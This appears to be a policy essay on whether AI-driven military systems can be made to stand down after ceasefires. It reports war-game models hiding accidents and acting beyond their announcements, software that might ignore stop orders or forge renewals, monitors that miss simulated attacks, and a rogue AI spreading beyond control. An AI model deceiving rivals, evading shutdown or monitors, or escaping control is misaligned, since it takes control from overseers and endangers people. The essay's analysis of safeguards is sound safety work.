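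Still, the rules probably don't explain everything. On the game's hidden escalation scale, which ran up to 1,000, returning to the starting positions counted as 0 and the smallest concession, a symbolic gesture of restraint, counted as −5. Models returned to the starting positions 45 times but never made that concession, though it would have given up almost no extra territory. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than capitulation, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The second explanation seems more likely, since models read in several scenarios that a concession would ruin their reputation.

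The sample is also small. Even if a model made a concession in 13% of games like these, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 21 games.

### Refusing to concede and refusing an order

The models in these war games played heads of state, so the decision to stop was theirs, and nobody above them ordered them to. Their refusal to concede therefore doesn't show that they would disobey an order to stand down. A general who argues against a ceasefire may still carry it out faithfully. The shutdown tests did include an order, but the models in them faced no enemy.

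Combining the two would not be difficult. Researchers could make the model a fleet commander, let it fight for ten turns, and then have a simulated president order it home while the enemy was withdrawing. They could record whether each later action complied, then repeat the game with the enemy still attacking. Comparing the two versions would show how much the model's obedience depended on what the enemy was doing. Payne's results are a reason to run this experiment, but they don't predict its outcome.

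The games are more directly relevant to an AI that advises a president, since it could prolong a war without disobeying anyone.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne's game also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only that player learned that the change was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

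The prompts suggested that players consider using their public statements to tell a rival about an accident, but no model ever told its rival. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet, as when Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Opponents tended to interpret accidents as evidence of the other leader's aggressive character.

This threatens the last condition of a stand-down, that the other side can tell the system has obeyed. If a boat fired by mistake after a ceasefire, an AI system handling its government's messages might not tell the rival that the shot was an accident, even though that fact would be the most likely to calm the rival. Silence wasn't necessarily foolish in the game, though, because players couldn't prove that an accident was real and had reason to distrust each other's statements. At middle levels of escalation, for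 example, Claude's actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time.

### Later models, one decision at a time

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI tested eight models in 2026, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used. Each model read a short scenario and recommended one action from a fixed list, rather than playing a continuous game. The team wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Every model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

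On the escalation questions, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended actual use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Gemini recommended no escalation 58% of the time. These models look much more restrained than Payne's players, but in the second study nobody won territory and no rival responded, so the studies differ too much to show that newer models are safer.

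The scenarios weren't built around a retreating enemy, so the most useful finding for a stand-down is that the answers were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The team used a setting that allows some randomness, and reducing it would probably make the answers more consistent.

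Inconsistency matters because a withdrawal can involve many decisions, and a single attack can undo it. Suppose an AI adviser recommends holding fire 95% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, and commanders consult it 50 times while the fleets separate. The chance that it recommends holding fire all 50 times is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). A human officer who has decided to honour a ceasefire doesn't usually decide again every hour.

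The arms-control questions come closer to testing mutual restraint. The models could only cooperate or decline, and GLM and Gemini declined about 70% of the time. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option that let the models propose something else. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

A fixed list of actions can therefore make a model seem less likely to de-escalate than it is. Payne's players could attach conditions to their announcements, but they could not choose to withdraw on condition that the rival withdrew too. Models might do better in a phased withdrawal, where each side's next step depends on the other's last one. This is a guess based on 14 answers, and proposing a conditional deal is easier than keeping to it once the enemy has left itself open to attack.

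### What changes the behaviour

Instructions seem to matter considerably. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran the 14-day game with one smaller model that had no safety training, and reported promising early results from two simple interventions to control escalation. This makes it less likely that the escalation seen in 2024 was a fixed property of language models. But an intervention that works on one small model may not work on a larger one, or on one that is also instructed to win.

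Wording can also make models more likely to choose nuclear options. When Jensen and colleagues added two sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often. GPT-5.2 and GLM did so about 4 points more often, and the other five models showed no significant change. The country being advised had a larger effect than the wording, with the models choosing nuclear options on average 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

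The language of the instructions can also affect a model's choices. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) fixed the first nine rounds of an escalating crisis in which only one side had nuclear weapons, then asked nine models to choose that side's tenth move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English.

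Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. War games may therefore produce recommendations that a model would not give if the question seemed real. But a military is unlikely to buy a system that refuses to discuss its weapons, so a deployed model might behave more like the models did in the game.

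Deadlines had a large effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. In one game, it was behind on the last turn, after which whoever held more territory would take everything, and it reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike. The deadline games also used different and often more threatening scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

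If deadlines do affect how AI players behave, that matters for ceasefires. A truce that takes effect at noon on Friday is a deadline, particularly if the positions each side holds then are likely to become the border. An AI planner that had been restrained for weeks might recommend its largest attack on Friday morning. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to attack by agreeing that ground taken in the final days won't count toward the border. Developers could test their systems on crises with a fixed end as well as on open-ended ones.

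### Threats from a machine that nobody controls

In the war games, AI was the player, but a state could also use an automated system as a threat. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find such a threat more convincing. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

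All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses them. In one form of this threat, Putin keeps the final decision, while in the other he has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically when it detects a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one form of the threat, and the MPs read both in random order.

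An explicit threat of either kind worked better than the vague warning. In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%. Automation added to this among the public but did much less among MPs:

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up 0.6 points (not significant) |
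| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO doesn't cross it | up over 13 points | up 1.6 points (not significant) |
| Willingness to cross the line | strong opposition 20%, against 10.9% | support about 9 points lower |

The 2024 public survey removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The survey of MPs had only 117 respondents, so it could have been too small to detect a modest effect on their estimates.

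The 2023 respondents didn't see Russia as significantly more threatening when its nuclear threat was automated than when humans controlled it, perhaps because their fear was already high. Compared with the vague warning, both kinds of nuclear threat made respondents see Russia as more threatening, and increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government could gain the leverage immediately and face its rival's larger arsenal only years later. They don't recommend that any state adopt such a system.

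A rough comparison of the survey's risk estimates also suggests that automation gave people no more reason to comply. Under the human-controlled threat, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of an accident at 26.3% if it didn't, so complying seemed to lower the risk by about 12 percentage points. Under the automated threat, the figures were 39.1% and 28.2%, a difference of about 11 points. Among the public in 2023, automation raised both estimates by similar amounts, so the gap between them stayed roughly the same.

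By this measure, the machine made the whole situation look more dangerous but didn't make backing down look more worthwhile. The measure is crude because the second question covered only accidents and the differences between the threats are small. It also doesn't explain why automation made both the 2023 respondents and the MPs less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain about a machine they couldn't bargain with, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

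These results give only limited support to the idea that a state can gain leverage from a system it can't recall. The fictional Russian system doesn't attack, except by accident, as long as NATO holds back, and the MPs were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. The survey didn't describe a weapon that might keep attacking after NATO complied, which would have weakened the reason to comply. The MPs also weren't asked how they would respond if Britain had switched on a similar system of its own.

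Payne worried about that last case in an earlier essay with the same title as his war-game study, *AI Arms and Influence*. He imagined a machine that could escalate a confrontation and that its owner couldn't restrain once it was running. The fear it caused would help the owner only if the enemy hadn't started a similar machine. With two running, he wrote, it isn't clear when either would back down. Each government would then depend on the other's machine to recognise a retreat and respond in kind. Claude failed to do this when Gemini de-escalated.

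## Kill switches and weapons that expire

A government can't count on a machine to recognise a retreat, so it needs a way to stop its own weapons regardless of what their software calculates. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets an authorised person halt a running system. Engineers worked on the problem long before machine learning, mostly for mines and missiles. Their record is firmer evidence than a simulated crisis because it comes from real hardware, but hardly any of that hardware could search for a way around its own off switch.

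### Stop orders by radio

In the simplest kill switch, a command post sends a coded radio message, and a receiver on the weapon compares the code with a stored copy. If the two match, the receiver cuts the engine, disarms the warhead or sets off a small explosive charge. Keeping the code secret lets the receiver identify a genuine order. The weapon is also fairly certain to obey if the receiver acts directly on the hardware instead of passing the order to the software that plans the attack. The main weakness is that the message may not arrive, in which case the weapon continues its attack. The other side can tell that the order worked only if it sees the weapon blow up or turn back.

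Safety officers at American test ranges have long been able to destroy a missile that flies off course. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put the same mechanism on operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who says the command feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. Its commander, General Power, objected that people with inside knowledge could use a recall or self-destruct device to turn the weapons into duds.

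To answer this fear, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) proposed a system for missiles launched by accident or without authority, in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. Sensors would detect the launch and alert a control centre. If the national leadership decided to abort, satellites would relay a destruct code to the missile, and the target country would receive a warning with the missile's position and path. The radio link would be easy to build, since a satellite in high orbit would need a transmitter of only about 12 watts.

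Frankel's destruct code is a random number agreed in advance, not an encrypted sentence, so an enemy who intercepts one code learns nothing about the next. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. The receiver accepts only a few attempts, and even 100 guesses would give an enemy only about a 1 in 43 million chance of finding the code. Splitting each code between several sites would make it harder to steal.

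None of this rules out a well-placed spy, and Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that a president would want to hear there was no risk at all. Frankel therefore added a "disable code" that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send the disable code, which would make a stolen destruct code useless.

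This answers the general's objection, but it means no one can recall the weapon once the war begins. That matters little for a missile that lands within half an hour, but a boat with fuel for 100 days would have no kill switch left when peace came. To be able to recall the boat, a navy would have to keep the kill switch on throughout the war and accept some risk that the enemy steals the code.

Frankel also considered whether a president who could destroy missiles in flight might launch them to play chicken with a rival. He thought the history of nuclear weapons made this unlikely. This tactic seems more plausible with unmanned boats, since sending them out isn't suicidal and a leader who trusts that they can be recalled may send them sooner.

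### Locks that need a code to open

A permissive action link is an electronic lock on a nuclear weapon. War on the Rocks describes it as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. The weapon is locked by default, and the crew can't fire it without the code, which arrives with the order to use the weapon. In Frankel's words, the purpose is to separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it.

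The United States began fitting these locks to its overseas weapons in the 1960s, when it already had about 20,000 nuclear weapons. In 1990 it still had none on the thousands of weapons aboard its ships and submarines, where it relied on human procedures. Frankel found retired submarine commanders firmly opposed to the locks. They were also uneasy about his destruct system, mainly because it could make the weapons less reliable, but they preferred it to the locks if they had to choose.

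A coded lock comes close to guaranteeing that a weapon nobody has released won't act. The weapon was never free to act, so it needs no stop order, and jamming only keeps it locked. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Air Force similarly requires safeguards for the software around its missiles that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

Once the crew has entered the code and launched the missile, however, the lock can no longer stop it. A navy could make the lock close again after every shot, so that each attack needed a new code. The boats would then stop attacking soon after the navy stopped sending codes, but they would need a working link for every attack, which the navy had bought autonomous boats to avoid. It would be more practical to require a new code at the harbour before each patrol. This would keep boats in port after a ceasefire but wouldn't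 stop those already at sea. In either case, the rival couldn't see from outside whether the lock was closed.

### Switches that the software can't reach

A physical interlock is a break in a circuit that the weapon's main computer cannot close. The planning software can send a command to fire, but current reaches the gun only if a separate device has closed the circuit. That device can be as simple as a relay, a pressure switch or a clock. Frankel gives the example of a modern intercontinental missile, whose nuclear warhead nobody can detonate in the silo by sending a signal, because it arms only in flight.

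The interlock addresses obedience, the condition that most worries theorists. Even if the software scores staying in the strait above going home, it can't fire a gun that has no power. An interlock that cuts the power immediately also leaves the software no time to interfere, unlike the button in Palisade's robot experiment.

However, an interlock covers only the parts connected to it. A boat with disabled guns can still ram a ship or send target coordinates to a missile battery. Maintenance crews may also bypass an interlock that often stops the weapon from working. If a radio receiver trips the interlock, jamming can still defeat it, while a clock needs no outside signal.

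### Mines with a time limit

An expiring authorisation combines an interlock with a clock. Before launch, the crew sets the clock to, for example, 12 hours. Each genuine renewal message resets it, and if it runs out, the interlock opens and the weapon can no longer attack. To order a stand-down, the government stops sending renewals. The weapon doesn't have to receive or authenticate a message to stand down, but it may keep fighting until the clock runs out. The other side can't see the clock, so it needs some other evidence that the weapon has stopped.

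States agreed to a rule of this kind for sea mines in 1907. Hague Convention VIII banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them no longer controlled them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes when they missed. At the end of a war, each power had to do its utmost to remove its own mines, and had to tell a former enemy where it had laid anchored mines off that enemy's coast.

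The convention had large loopholes. A state that didn't yet own suitable mines promised only to convert its stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules also applied only if every state fighting in the war was a party. The article *Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* concludes that for this and other reasons the convention has never strictly applied in a war since 1907. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The article does credit the convention with shaping customary law on sea mines. This precedent shows that naval powers could accept a time limit in a treaty, but not that they would keep to it in a war.

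*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on land mines, later set limits on how many mines may fail to expire. The limits cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, and those that soldiers place by hand outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, and after 120 days no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine.

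If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first just meets its limit, the backup can be allowed to fail in at most 1% of the mines that remain (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). An army that laid 10,000 mines could still have up to 1,000 live ones after a month and 10 after four months. The backup is usually a battery without which the mine can't explode, and the protocol requires such a component to run out irreversibly. This backup works without a radio, a code or a software decision.

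The protocol has gaps too. Governments could put off compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. Scattered anti-vehicle mines have to meet a weaker standard, "to the extent feasible", and anti-ship mines at sea are outside the treaty. The time limits protect civilians who return to their fields months later, so they are much too long for a naval crisis. If a ceasefire came two days after an army scattered its mines, the army could comply fully and still have live mines on the ground four weeks later. But a maximum failure rate by a fixed date would suit autonomous weapons well if the deadline were set in hours instead of days.

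### When silence means fire

An expiring authorisation stops a weapon when its government goes silent, whereas in the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, the government's silence helped to release weapons. Soviet planners designed Perimeter to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says the system would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it couldn't establish a link to the leadership, give launch authority to a lower-level official operating it.

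Much of what is public about how Perimeter worked comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it and spoke to Nicholas Thompson for *Wired* in 2009. In his account, the system was normally dormant, and a senior official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a line to the General Staff. If the line was open and no further signs of attack came for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut itself down, on the assumption that surviving leaders could give their own orders. If the line was dead, launch authority passed to the officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

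Perimeter therefore had its own way of standing down, and people made the final decision to launch. It is less clear how the leadership would have switched it off if a crisis had ended without any explosions. Presumably the officials who had turned it on could also turn it off, but this is an inference, and one former officer's account is weak evidence of how a secret system worked.

This design is weakest when a war stops early. Suppose a few nuclear explosions destroy the communications lines, and the two governments then agree to a ceasefire over some surviving channel. The officers in the bunker would have sensor readings of an attack, no contact with Moscow and the authority to launch. They might still wait for news, but an automatic system would launch unless its designers had anticipated this case.

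Whether a weapon should stop or be free to attack when it stops receiving signals depends on what its owner fears more. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate might reject expiring authorisations for its nuclear forces, because an enemy could then disarm them by destroying whatever sends the renewals. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect such states to be the most willing to accept risky automation, and warn that uncrewed nuclear delivery platforms could get out of control or be hacked. A government has much less reason to let boats that carry only conventional weapons attack when signals stop.

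### Ten thousand units

Even a good kill switch fails sometimes. If 10,000 units each stop with 99.9% reliability, an average of 10 will keep fighting. If the failures are independent, the chance that every unit stops is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%. To have a 99% chance that they all stop, each unit could fail only about once in a million attempts.

Testers would struggle to demonstrate such a rate. As a rule of thumb, they would need 3,000 stop orders without a failure to claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, and about three million to claim a failure rate of one in a million.

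Independence is also a doubtful assumption when every unit runs the same program. At the other extreme, a single software fault could have a 0.1% chance of making the whole force ignore the order:

| 10,000 units, each 99.9% reliable | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that keep fighting | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that every unit stops | 0.0045% | 99.9% |
| Typical number that keep fighting if any do | about 10 | 10,000 |

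A shared fault is worse than separate faults in ten boats, even though it would usually cause no trouble. A navy can plan for ten stray boats. It can give the rival their last known positions and send its own ships to sink them. But if 10,000 boats attack after a ceasefire, the war has resumed, and the rival will probably respond before anyone has found the fault.

Shared faults are also harder to find in advance. Independent faults appear in ordinary testing about as often as they will in use. A fault that depends on a particular date, message or sensor reading can stay hidden through thousands of tests and then affect every unit on the same day. An enemy who discovered it could trigger it on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft shared a design, so those that hadn't crashed were also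 at risk.

Backups lose much of their value too. Suppose each of the 10,000 units has two kill switches, and each switch fails once in a thousand times. If the failures are unrelated, both switches fail together once in a million times, and the expected number of units that keep fighting is 0.01. Reliability engineers often allow for common causes by assuming that some fraction β of failures hits both devices at once. With β at 5%, the chance that both fail is

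0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

which is about 51 times higher, and the expected number rises to 0.5. A second switch helps most when it has nothing in common with the first. A battery that runs down is a better backup for a software command than another software command would be.

### Jamming over Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use jamming heavily, and the drones have changed in response. Jamming diverted about 40% of the Russian drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president (Dima, 2026, *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești*, citing the news agency EFE). Those drones relied on satellite navigation. Russia switched to radio control, which let operators steer drones to their targets in real time, and its attacks on bridges and depots became more effective in October.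 Ukraine then built a system to jam the radio signals as well. Many drones that lose the signal keep flying, disoriented, over Kyiv and the surrounding area instead of crashing.

Newer drones do without the signal. Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that autonomous drones still hit Kyiv, although the city's jamming blocks those that use satellite navigation or radio control. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, drones with autonomous guidance struck the city on 2 December, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

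Most drones in the war are less independent. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), published in a Norwegian engineering weekly in June, reported that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target. For many drones, that stretch is 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects to need operators for years. He warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

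*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a July attack in which Russian operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone, which had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. No one can correct or recall such a drone after launch, even if a ceasefire begins while it is in the air.

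Jamming makes autonomy useful to the attacker, but it also blocks the stop order, because the same link carries the order to hit a depot and the order to turn back. A drone built to work without that link will complete its attack even after its government has made peace.

The side under attack has the most to gain from a recall, but it also operates the jammers. If Moscow ordered its drones home, Ukrainian jamming could keep the order from reaching them. Ukraine could switch the jammers off, but this would also let Russian operators steer any drones that were still attacking. The two governments might agree to leave one frequency open for recall codes, but each side would then be tempted to send forged recalls on it during the war. An engineer might reasonably respond by building a drone that accepts no radio commands after launch.

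Today's attack drones fly for hours at most. If both governments stopped launching them at midnight, the last ones would have crashed or struck by the next day. Those already in the air could still do terrible damage in Kyiv that night, but the danger would not last 90 days. Weapons that can wait for weeks, such as boats, mines and drones that recharge themselves, could remain dangerous long after both sides stopped deploying them.

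### The price of weapons that lapse

When a weapon's authorisation expires unless renewed, jamming causes the weapon to stop instead of preventing it from being stopped. An enemy has a reason to forge stop orders but not renewals, which would keep the weapons attacking him. An officer who opposes the peace or a third country that wants the war to continue would have a reason to forge renewals, and so possibly would the weapon's own planning software. The key that signs renewals should therefore never be on the weapon, and the clock should be inside the interlock. The software might gain by ignoring a stop order that could be false, but it can't extend its permission by ignoring messages.

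The cost is that the enemy can now end an attack by jamming the renewals for long enough. How much this matters depends on the length of the authorisation. Suppose boats go out for 48 hours and try to renew their permission once an hour. If every attempt has the same independent chance of being blocked, the chance that a boat's permission lapses during the mission is:

| Authorisation lasts | Half of attempts blocked | Nine in ten attempts blocked |
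|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 98% | almost 100% |
| 6 hours | 30% | over 99% |
| 12 hours | 0.5% | 91% |
| 24 hours | under 0.001% | 27% |

The left-hand column also shows the longest time that a boat could keep fighting after its government stopped sending renewals. Under moderate jamming, a 12-hour authorisation is a good choice because it almost never lapses by accident and limits the danger after a ceasefire to half a day at most. Under heavy jamming, no setting works well. Real jamming also tends to come in long stretches, so failures cluster and authorisations lapse more often than these figures suggest.

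An enemy who learned that the boats' permissions lapse after 12 hours could jam them for that long and attack once the whole fleet had stopped fighting. Varying the length from boat to boat would help, but the longest permission would then determine how long a boat out of contact could keep fighting after both sides de-escalate. Commanders who expect jamming will also ask for long permissions, and in a desperate war they will probably get them. A milder form of the same pressure led to the nine-year deferral in the mine protocol.

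Designers can reduce the military disadvantage of a lapse by removing permissions one at a time. A boat could lose permission to attack after 12 hours but keep permission to navigate for another two days, so that it can return home instead of drifting into enemy hands. However, a boat that is still moving will worry the other side.

Expiry seems worth its drawbacks for weapons that stay out for days and can reach a satellite or relay ship some of the time. It adds little to a drone that flies for only three hours. It is a poor fit for a ship's defensive system, because a lapse during an attack could kill the crew, who are close enough to switch the system off by hand. It also doesn't protect against faults shared by the whole fleet, such as a bug in the renewal clock.

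### Systems that are only software

A planning agent has no warhead to disarm, and it may run on many machines at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that "there's no single plug to pull." Companies have started to build partial substitutes. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause any activity that an AI monitor flags as dangerous unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The activity therefore stops if staff are unsure, as it would under an expiring authorisation.

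However, monitoring can miss a great deal. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. A government can order a ceasefire shutdown without a monitor detecting a problem first, but it still has to find every running copy of the AI. A monitor that misses hostile behaviour may also miss a copy that nobody listed.

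Another approach is to block the access an agent needs to act. "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, cancels the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it use other systems. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This resembles a physical interlock because a program without valid keys can keep calculating but can't send orders through systems that check for those keys.

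Delegation makes it harder to revoke an AI's authority. Suppose a planning agent asks ten other agents to arrange fuel, reconnaissance and strikes, and each has its own credentials. Cancelling the planner's credentials leaves the ten running. Engineers can prevent this by having a separate server issue all credentials and never letting a delegated credential outlast the original. If the planner's authority ends at 18:00, so does the authority of every agent below it, even if no one has a complete list of them. But this rule can't cancel an order that a missile battery has already accepted, or stop a copy of an agent on a computer that never checks with the server.

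The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 to build the check into the chips. Advanced AI chips would need a valid licence to run, according to Axios, so an unauthorised copy would lose its computing power wherever it was running. The think tank said that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to get around, and that countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had it. Armed forces might refuse for the same reason the Strategic Air Command did, because whoever controlled the licences could shut down their computers in a war.

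Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined the extreme case for RAND, asking what the United States could do quickly and alone if an AI outside human control had spread across the world's computers and threatened humanity. One option was to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

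Shutting down the internet looked little better. American organisations run 9 of the 12 groups of root servers that underpin the system for looking up web addresses. If all 12 went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet. Vermeer also considered releasing other AI tools to delete the rogue AI or take over the computing power it was using. He judged this speculative, and the tools might also get out of control.

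Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. That is a much harder case than a military planning agent on known servers. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, the obvious way to stop such an agent. A government can cut the power to its own data centre within minutes, but this works only while every copy of the agent is still inside. Somebody also has to know whose system it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advising a US president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents found that attribution was a key need.

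## Verifying that both sides have stood down

A government that has recalled its boats and cut the power to its planning software still has to convince its rival that it has done so. Arms-control inspectors, who have decades of practice in confirming that missiles and bombers are gone, have almost no practice in confirming that a computer program has stopped running. The main official texts on military AI don't require them to do this.

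### What states have promised so far

None of these texts obliges a state to halt its systems when a rival de-escalates, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has some useful wording. As of March, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June the White House ordered a new version, due by September. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls for enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so should break off or get an operator's input before continuing. The department also wants to be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways.

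These clauses protect the commander's intentions, so if the rival withdraws but the commander intends to keep attacking, boats that keep attacking comply with the directive. The directive also excludes mines and unarmed platforms, such as mines that a recalled boat has already laid or a scouting drone that keeps passing targets to a missile battery.

A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted in June 2026 would add to these requirements if it became law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would need a method of termination, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. Such records could be valuable evidence after a ceasefire, but the article mentions no provision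 for showing them to a rival.

American policy also leans against any off switch that two states could share. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no adversary or company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds the words "without prior approval". That wording may permit a switch that Washington had accepted in a treaty, though this is clearly not the memorandum's purpose.

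The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says that states should have safeguards against failure, such as "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. This would cover boats that ignored a recall, but would not help if a government never sent the recall. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not, and it isn't binding. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also urged prudence in developing military AI, but set no rule for conventional weapons or for what systems should do once a crisis ends.

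The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could eventually produce binding rules. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Before the review conference of November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed opening negotiations, and campaigners including Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted them finished within a year. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". Experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

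The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) suggested that states limit how long an autonomous weapon can operate, where it can operate, and how many attacks it can make. These limits could help with a stand-down if rivals shared them, because each would know the latest time at which the other's weapons could still attack. The draft didn't ask states to share these limits. It did encourage them to exchange their practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with an exception for national security.

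The final report of September 2026 is weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, and doesn't list deactivation among the cuts. Losing traceability matters most for verification, since an inspector would want to trace an attack to the order or fault that caused it.

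Even a binding treaty along these lines might not require a stand-down. The talks are about which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate. That law governs how armies fight and generally allows attacks on enemy troops who are retreating but haven't surrendered.

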